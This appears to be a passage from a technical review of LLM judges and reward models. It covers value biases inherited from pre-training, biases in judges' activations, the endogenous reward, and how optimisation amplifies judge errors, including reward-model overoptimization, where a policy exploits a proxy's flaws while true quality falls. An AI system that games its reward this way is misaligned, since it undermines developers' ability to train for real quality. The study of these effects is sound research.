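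Developers can use human labels to learn how much weight each judge deserves, but a small number of labels is enough only for a simple rule. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) combined seven judges on four benchmarks in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. One method learned a separate prediction for every combination of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no verdicts can combine in 128 ways, many of which hardly occur in a small sample. Simpler methods, such as a weighted average, had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The method with separate predictions did better on constructed data where the right answer depended jointly on six judges' verdicts, once there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

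If the policy is from the same model family as one judge, adding judges from other families can offset that judge's leniency, but scoring each answer then requires several calls. Adding judges protects much less against errors that all of them make, and training will push the policy toward those errors.

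## Studies that trace preferences back to pre-training

A judge's verdicts alone can't show whether a bias comes from pre-training or post-training. To find out, researchers can compare a model before and after post-training, or give different base models identical further training and check whether the difference between them persists. Most of this work concerns trained reward models rather than off-the-shelf judges, partly because researchers can compute a trained reward model's numerical score for thousands of answers.

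### One-word answers from ten reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3. Sorting the scores gives the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling could miss.

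They ran the search on ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Two of these came from the same developer, who used the same preference data for both. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance in how far the models' token rankings differed.

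Some of the biases the search found probably don't come from pre-training. Several reward models gave very low scores to references to identity groups, such as "Black people" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suspect a side effect of training for harmlessness. If the hateful answer in a pair mentions a group and the preferred answer doesn't, a reward model can learn to penalize the mention itself. This bias would come from preference data, so an off-the-shelf judge could have it only if its own post-training included similar pairs.

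*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, is the main study of inheritance. It uses the same ten reward models but 54 prompts, all rewordings of the original question. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring a whole vocabulary on every prompt would have taken too much computation, so for this test the team scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One dictionary, the Big Two, lists words of agency, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

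When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen result from a Llama-based model would favour agency more than a randomly chosen Gemma-based result about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

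Both groups of models scored communion words such as "love" and "friendship" highly, but only the Llama-based models also had agency words such as "freedom" and "opportunity" among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in the top ten, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The second dictionary covers five moral concerns. On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal on the question about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity pointed the same way on both questions. These three results are weaker evidence of a difference in values than the result on agency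 and communion, because a reward model that ranks authority words higher on both questions may just give high scores to that vocabulary.

Size or training recipe could also explain part of the difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models, because the ten public models are not a controlled sample. Three of the four built on Gemma have 27 billion parameters, while none of those built on Llama has more than 8 billion, and three developers made eight of the ten.

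### The same split before any reward training

If the reward models inherited the split, the language models they came from should have it too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to 82 Big Two nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pre-training showed the pattern found in the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing.

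This is the study's strongest evidence that the split begins in pre-training, because these versions had not yet gone through instruction tuning or preference training. It doesn't identify the cause, since Gemma and Llama differ in training text, text filtering, tokenizer and architecture, and comparing two finished models can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

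The next step turns the comparison around and asks what reward would have turned Gemma into Llama. Given a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a reward $r$, the formula derived earlier gives the optimal policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty. Here we know both policies and want the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$$

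The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so we can write it as a constant $c(x)$. Now let any model $\pi_1$ take the place of the starting policy and any other model $\pi_2$ the place of the optimum:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

This is the implicit reward between the two models. Christian and colleagues write $\beta$ as the factor in front of the logarithm, which would be correct if $\beta$ were the weight of the penalty, but the ranking of the answers is the same either way. Such a reward exists for any two models, as long as $\pi_1$ gives some probability to everything $\pi_2$ can produce, so its existence is not evidence of how the models were made. The answers it ranks highest and lowest are the interesting part.

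In practice, the raw log ratio ranks the wrong things highest. Nearly all tokens in a vocabulary are absurd answers with minute probabilities, and a ratio of two minute numbers can be huge. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log ratio by the average probability of the token under the two models. With $p$ for the probability under $\pi_1$ and $q$ for the probability under $\pi_2$, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

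$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Invented figures show the effect of the weighting:

| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Log ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray symbol | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.91 | about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The stray symbol ranks first by raw log ratio, although neither model would ever output it. The weighting reduces its score to almost zero. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every score but not its size, so the result doesn't depend on which model is treated as the start. However, the weighted score is a diagnostic and no longer the reward in the formula above, so training Gemma on it would not produce Llama.

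To check that the score detects real changes in values, the team trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the prompts with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original in the chat format used for training, those ten words ranked highest.

Among the 85,517 tokens shared by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a pair of asterisks, the code for bold type. Other tokens are harder to interpret. "Friend", sixth on Llama's side, is presumably the beginning of "Friendship", but the third token, "Un", could just as easily be the start of "Unity" or "Understanding".

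"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size, with one exception. Christian and colleagues read this as a sign that the effect is robust and increasing, but part of the growth may come from larger models being more confident in a single word. In the invented example, if Gemma's probability $p$ for "Freedom" fell from 0.05 to 0.0005 and Llama's probability $q$ stayed at 0.40, the score would rise from 0.47 to 1.34. The published scores fit this explanation. In the comparison with the largest Gemma, "Love" is the only token that scores below −0.001, so that model seems to put almost all its probability on one word.

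Log ratios are also of limited use for predicting how a reward model behaves on longer answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that reward models that compute their score from a language model's own probabilities rely more on superficial token-level cues and generalise worse than those with a separate output layer, even with identical data and base models.

### How much preference training removes

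Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct to see what happens to the split during reward training. They trained both on the same data in the same way, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The data came from Skywork, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and Unified Feedback, from which they drew sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

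On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, then stabilised without ever closing. Changes in the scores for individual words show that each model moved toward the other. The Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered those for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered those for "accuracy" and "decision".

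The final gap depended much more on the amount of data than on its source. About 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even the largest set was not enough for a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its reward models favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's, and on Skywork the gap seemed to widen during training. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved the model's preferences.

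This split probably persists because preference data contain little information about such questions. Pairs that compare two programs or two recipes don't show whether freedom is greater than love, so a reward model's score on that question has to come from what the model already contained. The use of LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, may also have made the split harder to remove. Training all the weights might move a reward model further from its base. The figure of 100,000 pairs is based on one prompt, two dimensions of value and models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, so it's better read as an order of magnitude than as a threshold.

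These training runs separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, but not the effect of pre-training from that of post-training, because both base models had already been instruction-tuned by Google or Meta. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, by Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), has the same limit. They gave language models scenes in which, for example, a speaker who thinks a cake deserves one star has to tell the baker how it tasted. They used the chosen replies to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, to being kind and to appearing to be either. They then tracked these value weights through eight training runs, one for each combination of two instruction-tuned models, two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the base model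 seemed to affect the final value weights more than the dataset or the algorithm did.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a cleaner design to separate the effects of pre-training and instruction data. They trained two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. To measure anchoring, for example, they compared how much a model chose to allocate when asked directly with how much it chose when the prompt first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if instruction data cause them, while models that share a base should if the cause is pre-training.

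Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same base had more similar biases. Based on the average distances they report between the models' lists of bias scores, models with the same base were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were about 4 percent closer. Only the grouping by base was significant in a permutation test. In a finer analysis of 6,000 scenario scores, both groupings were significant, but the base still mattered more. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

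A pre-trained model can be the source of a bias even if it shows none when tested. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, in OLMo and T5. On valid arguments, both pre-trained models scored near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. Tuning made the bias visible, but the base model largely determined its direction, so comparing scores only before and after tuning would misleadingly point to the instruction data as the source.

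The experiment has limits. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pre-training text. The advantage of 11 percent suggests that the grouping is loose, and none of the 32 biases concerns grading answers. Itzhak and colleagues also tested only instruction tuning, and later stages may have a larger effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) trained models on synthetic preference data whose values they could control, and found that different preference algorithms produced different values from the same data. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that trained reward models can pick up labelling artefacts, and with them sycophancy or superficial style preferences. Post-training clearly creates some biases and changes others, but some differences between base models survive it, which is the evidence for pre-training's influence.

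### From reward models to off-the-shelf judges

If preference training removes part of an inherited bias, a model that skips this training should keep all of it. An off-the-shelf judge would then resemble a reward model at the start of training, when the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest, so a developer choosing a judge would also be choosing its values.

The inference is reasonable but loose. At the start of reward training, the new output layer is untrained, so its scores don't measure quality. The first version that Christian and colleagues saved had already trained for 1,000 steps. An off-the-shelf judge never uses such a layer. It reads the answer with a grading prompt and writes a verdict. The probability that Llama would answer "Freedom" is not the same as the probability that it would grade "Freedom" above "Love". The work on self-preference showed that many judges favour text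 that is familiar to them, so the two probabilities are probably related, but nobody has measured how strong the link is for values. Leading models also receive far more post-training than these small reward models did, some of which may train them to judge.

Another weakness is that the answers tested are very short. Exhaustive search is practical only at that length, and users rarely ask a model to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The 2025 study used an optimisation method to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and saw similar patterns, but even a nine-token answer is much shorter than an essay. In an ordinary reply, correctness and clarity may outweigh a small preference for words about agency. The inherited preference would matter most where answers are otherwise equal, for instance in advice on whether to take a job far from one's family. Having Llama and Gemma score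 the same pairs of such replies would test this directly.

If the effect carries over, it could enter training through both the starting policy and the reward, because the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the starting policy by an exponential of the reward. Suppose a Llama policy initially writes the reply that favours independence twice as often as the one that favours family, and a Llama judge scores it 0.1 higher. At $\beta = 10$, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. A judge from another model family might shift the odds the other way, though it would add preferences of its own.

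### Whose opinions the scores match

Opinion surveys measure values more broadly than single words do. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American public opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted the rewards into shares that add up to one, with each answer's share proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and measured how far these shares were from the answers of 60 demographic groups. On the resulting alignment score, 1 means a perfect match.

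Overall match with people depended mostly on which reward model was used. On a second dataset, PRISM, the best model's match with all respondents was 0.930 and the worst model's was 0.732. But the groups matched best were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and people with more extreme political views were among those they matched worst.

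Because the seven reward models differ in both base model and preference data, this agreement can't be attributed to either. It may partly result from how alignment is measured. A reward model that gives three ordered answers equal rewards, and so equal shares, would have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 40, 30 and 30 percent, but only 0.65 with a group that splits 80, 10 and 10. Reward models whose scores differ little between answers will therefore all seem closest to groups with divided opinions and furthest from groups that mostly agree, such as people at the political extremes.

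The reward models showed no such agreement on stereotypes. One question describes a Christian man and a Muslim man fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, without giving enough information to tell. On questions of this type, one reward model never chose the option for insufficient information, and another chose it most of the time. Elle collected most of these data in 2024, and the models are small and old by current standards.

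Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person to the prompt or telling them to answer as a member of a group. This hardly changed the rewards, and most models matched a group better without these additions. Off-the-shelf judges probably respond more, because instruction tuning trains them to follow such directions. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to be kind, the models' replies shifted in the expected direction, and further than people's did. So a developer can at least state in the prompt which values a judge should apply, but OpenAI cautions that the written criteria given to such judges are "only minimally calibrated" to human preferences.

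### Biases in a judge's internal activations

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in seven off-the-shelf language models prompted to act as judges. The judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10, without written reasoning. The researchers then made surface changes to each answer, for instance by adding a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score for every judge, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had little effect on average, and praise from a supposed majority lowered the score from Llama 3.1 8B.

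For three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads a text. Let $h_l(x)$ be the hidden state at layer $l$ for an input $x$. For pairs in which the cue had changed the score, they computed

$$\Delta h_l = h_l(x_{\text{biased}}) - h_l(x_{\text{base}})$$

These differences were not scattered at random. For each type of bias, three to five directions captured most of them at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The team then took the main direction $v_l$, scaled to length one, and added a multiple of it while the judge was reading:

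$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha v_l$$

With a positive $\alpha$, the judge scored an unaltered answer as if it contained the cue, and with a negative $\alpha$, it scored an altered answer almost as if the cue were absent. Random directions of the same length moved the scores at most about a tenth as much, and the direction for a different bias moved them less than half as much. So the bias has a specific place in the judge's computation, although Xu and colleagues don't claim that a cue affects the score only this way.

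The directions also help predict errors. A simple linear classifier used them to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to build it, the classifier ranked a random affected case above a random unaffected one 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a language model that only read the text. A developer with access to the weights could use such a signal to discard doubtful rewards during training. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues, described earlier, builds on a similar idea for trained reward models.

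None of these findings shows when the bias arose. All three models had been through post-training, and a direction in their hidden states could have formed at any stage of training. The results of Itzhak and colleagues suggest that such a direction might exist in a pre-trained model without yet affecting what the model writes. Pre-trained versions of all three models are public, so researchers could look for the same directions in them and test whether post-training created the directions or only made them affect the score.

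## What theory says about optimising an imperfect judge

### A reward inside the language model

If pre-training leaves preferences in a language model, a preference for good answers may be among them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, which they call the endogenous reward. It requires only one model, unlike the implicit reward in the previous section, which compares two.

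The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. The method assumes that in situation $s$ the expert takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action, including what may follow from it. For text, the situation is the prompt and the words so far, and the action is the next token. The method fits $Q$ by making the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Next-token training does the same with the model's logits $f(s,a)$, because the model gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{f(s,a)}$ and training makes the recorded text as probable as possible. The logits therefore solve the inverse problem and can serve as $Q$.

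To turn values into rewards, we subtract the value of the situation $s'$ that follows. With $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{f(s,a)}$ and the paper's temperature parameter set to 1, the reward for one token is

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

When we add up the tokens of an answer, every $V$ cancels except the first (the last is zero by convention), which leaves

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

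Since $V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the endogenous reward ranks answers by their probability under the model. For an answer of $T$ tokens, $\log \pi(y \mid x) = -T \log \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$, so this reward favours familiar text by definition, although the same preference counted as a bias in the tests of self-preference. The reward also penalises length. At a perplexity of 2, an answer of 10 tokens scores −6.9 and one of 100 tokens scores −69, before adding $V(x)$.

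The algebra is sound, but treating likely text as good text requires an assumption. Li and colleagues assume that the expert's text follows the true reward in the way described above. An answer one point better than another answer to the same prompt would then appear $e$ (about 2.7) times as often. Much of the web doesn't fit this assumption. If a misconception appears nine times as often as its correction, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the misconception 2.2 points more reward. An answer that can be phrased in many ways also gets less reward for each phrasing. Suppose a model answers correctly half of the time, spread evenly over 100 phrasings, and gives one stock refusal 20 percent of the time. The refusal is 40 times as probable as any single correct answer, so it gets 3.7 points more reward. The assumption is more plausible for instruction tuning, where developers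 select the sample answers for quality.

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is loose. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log probabilities for any token in any context. For answers of $H$ tokens, Li and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most $H\varepsilon/2$. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so for answers of 100 tokens the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02. The model's probability for every token in every context must then be within about 2 percent of the expert's.

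The formula for the optimal policy shows what training on this reward would do. Substituting $\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

Training therefore makes probable answers more probable. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy changes these to 78, 20 and 2 percent. This raises accuracy if the first answer is correct but lowers it if the second is. Li and colleagues also prove that the upper bound on the trained policy's shortfall from the expert grows with $H$, while the bound for the starting policy grows with $H^2$. This favours training, but a lower upper bound does not prove that the shortfall is smaller.

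Their experiments are consistent with this sharpening. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against its own endogenous reward, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. In their printed example, the untrained model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Sharpening could stop such drifting without adding mathematical knowledge. They sampled the untrained model's answers in this comparison at a temperature of 0.6. Comparing the trained model with the untrained model's single most probable answer instead would show how much of the gain required training.

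Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge pairs of answers from RM-Bench. It scored 70.2 percent, compared with 44.2 to 64.6 percent for three ways of prompting the same model as a judge and 70.1 percent for the best of four trained reward models. It did well on chat and safety but scored only 56.7 percent on mathematics and 53.2 percent on code, where a frequent answer is least likely to be correct. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so its score cannot be attributed to pre-training alone. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the same benchmark when prompted as an ordinary judge.

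A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" to "Is the answer correct?" is a special case of the theory, with "Yes" as the text whose probability matters. Li and colleagues conclude that the theory justifies such judges, but it does so only if people in the training text said "Yes" more often the more correct the answer was. This is more plausible for marked exams than for comment threads. Li and colleagues also warn that training on the endogenous reward could amplify biases from the training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* found that rewards computed from a model's own probabilities also generalise poorly.

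### How training enlarges a small bias

Amplification can happen with any judge. Suppose a policy gives each of two equally good answers 50 percent of the time, and the judge adds 0.5 to the score of one of them, perhaps because its tone is flatter. At $\beta = 4$, the odds change by a factor of $e^{4 \times 0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the optimal policy gives the favoured answer about 88 percent of the time ($7.4/8.4$). This shift raises the average reward by 0.19 and the KL penalty by only 0.08.

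Rare features can grow even more. If 1 percent of the starting policy's answers have a feature that earns an unjustified 0.5 of extra reward, the share rises to 7 percent at $\beta = 4$ and 60 percent at $\beta = 10$. A test on the starting policy's answers would therefore contain few examples of a feature that appears in most answers after optimisation.

In the example with two answers, the policy loses variety but no quality, because the answers are equally good. Quality suffers when the bias is larger than a real difference in quality. If the favoured answer is worse by 0.3, the judge still scores it 0.2 higher, and at $\beta = 4$ the policy gives the worse answer 69 percent of the time.

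If the judge's error never exceeds $\delta$ on any answer, replacing the true reward with the judge's changes any policy's average reward by at most $\delta$. The judge can underrate the best policy by up to $\delta$ and overrate the selected policy by up to $\delta$, so the selected policy falls short of the best by at most $2\delta$, measured by average true reward minus the KL penalty. This bound is useful only if the error is small on every answer the policy could write, which an accuracy test on a fixed set of answers cannot show.

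Random errors that change with every judgement do less harm than a systematic bias, because they slow training but do not push the policy in any particular direction. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two answers gets the extra 0.5. Over 1,000 judgements, the average lead of either answer is zero with a standard error of 0.016, so the policy stays close to 50 percent. With a systematic bias, the average lead would still be 0.5.

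Some of a judge's errors follow no pattern across answers but recur whenever the judge scores the same answer. Suppose true quality and this kind of error are independent and normally distributed over the starting policy's answers, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The optimal policy then raises average quality by $\beta\sigma_q^2$ and average error by $\beta\sigma_e^2$. If the standard deviations are 1 for quality and 0.5 for error, 80 percent of the gain in reward is a gain in true quality and the rest is error. Quality still keeps rising as $\beta$ grows. A bias tied to tone or length is more dangerous, because the policy can learn the feature on some prompts and apply it to all the others.

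The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves toward higher reward, whether or not that reward is deserved. On a prompt where one answer is better by 0.5, the policy also comes to give that answer 88 percent of the time at $\beta = 4$. A stronger penalty, with $\beta = 1$, lowers the share to 62 percent in both cases, so it reduces improvement along with bias, but it also keeps the policy's answers closer to the kind on which the developer tested the judge.

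### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model affects the true quality of its answers. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the large model scored the policy's answers.

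They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $a$ and $b$ in place of the paper's $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the gain in true quality fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

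Here $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. Under best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks where the derivative $a - b - b\log d$ is zero, at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the reinforcement learning curve for the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$.

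| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The proxy's score generally keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who watches only the reward would see continued progress.

Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

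Independent noise of this kind cannot explain the fall, because if it were the only error, quality would keep rising with the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to staleness, as when a proxy keeps rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and training proxies on more data also improved the results. A larger policy did not make the problem worse, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same KL divergence.

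Adding a KL penalty did not change true quality at a given distance from the start, so it had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels should help more. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and retrains the proxy for each round, the final quality rises by $b\,d\log k$ under their formula. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. With the invented values, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 4$ from 1.23 to 4.00. A frozen off-the-shelf judge cannot improve in this way because it is not retrained on the answers it has overrated.

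The curves may not transfer exactly to off-the-shelf judges. Each proxy learned from the large reward model's labels, so its errors are failures to imitate that model. A prompted judge's errors come from its pre-training, its post-training and the wording of its prompt. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, and the experiment could not detect errors that the large reward model shares with people. A rise and fall requires only that the judge's errors grow faster than true quality as the policy moves away from its starting point. Reinforcement learning experiments are needed to test whether prompted judges behave this way.

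### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A judge can also rank answers perfectly and still teach the policy very little. For a single prompt, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the reward. If the judge gives all the policy's answers nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the tiny differences put the answers in the right order.

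Suppose the policy chooses between a better and a worse answer with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the log odds of choosing the better one on every prompt. The gradient of the expected score is then a quarter of the better answer's average lead in the judge's scores. A judge that always scores the better answer 0.02 higher gives a gradient of 0.005. A judge that is right on only 80 percent of prompts but always separates the answers by 2 points gives an average lead of $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ and a gradient of 0.3, which is 60 times as large.

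The spread of rewards depends on the policy as well as the judge. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 may give a weak model's answers clearly different scores but give every answer from a strong model a 7. It could therefore train the weak model well but hardly train the strong one at all. Some algorithms divide the rewards by their standard deviation. This restores the size of the gradient, but it also magnifies the judge's noise and weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

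A wide spread in a judge's scores is useful only if it reflects quality. If the scores differ mostly because of tone, the policy will quickly learn the preferred tone, and small differences in correctness will contribute little to the gradient.

### What a small sample of human labels can correct

A developer who distrusts a judge can have people label a small sample of answers and use those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on many more. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this saves few labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They consider evaluation, where the aim is to estimate the share of a model's answers that are correct.

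In an invented example, a judge passes 79 percent of 10,000 answers. People and the judge both assess another 200:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 150 | 20 |
| People fail | 12 | 18 |

People pass 170 of the 200 answers (85 percent) and the judge passes 162 (81 percent), so the judge seems to be 4 points too strict. Adding 4 points to 79 percent gives a corrected estimate of 83 percent. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over repeated samples.

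However, the correction is noisy because it comes from only 200 answers. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, while the human labels alone give 85 percent with a standard error of 2.5 points. Although the judge agrees with people on 84 percent of the answers, using it this way makes the estimate less precise. A weighted average of the two estimates is more precise than either. The best weight on the corrected estimate is 0.39, which gives 84.2 percent with a standard error of 2.3 points. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 247 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts save about 47 labels.

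The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using these two random samples can do better. They also prove that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The factor $\tau$ is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

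Suppose the model fails on a share $f$ of its answers and the judge is wrong at least that often. No rule based on the judge's verdict can then predict the failures better than assuming that every answer is correct, which is wrong on a share $f$. If an answer with a given verdict is correct with probability $m$, the best guess is wrong with probability $\min(m, 1-m)$, and the remaining variance in correctness, $m(1-m)$, is at least half of that. Averaged over the verdicts, the best guess is wrong on a share $f$, so the remaining variance is at least $f/2$. The variance before seeing the verdict was $f(1-f)$, which is less than $f$, so the verdict removes less than half of it.

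The bound is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 4. In tests with yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU exam questions and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the factor was often far below 2.

High agreement with people does not guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with people 84 percent of the time could still have a bias of up to 16 points in either direction. Without further information, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores are more than 32 points apart.

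A method that accepts some bias can fall outside the limit on unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, model the judge's two kinds of error separately. Let $t$ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes, $u$ the share of incorrect answers that it passes, and $\theta$ the model's true score. The judge's overall pass rate is $u + (t-u)\theta$, so a pass rate of $w$ implies

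$$\theta = \frac{w-u}{t-u}$$

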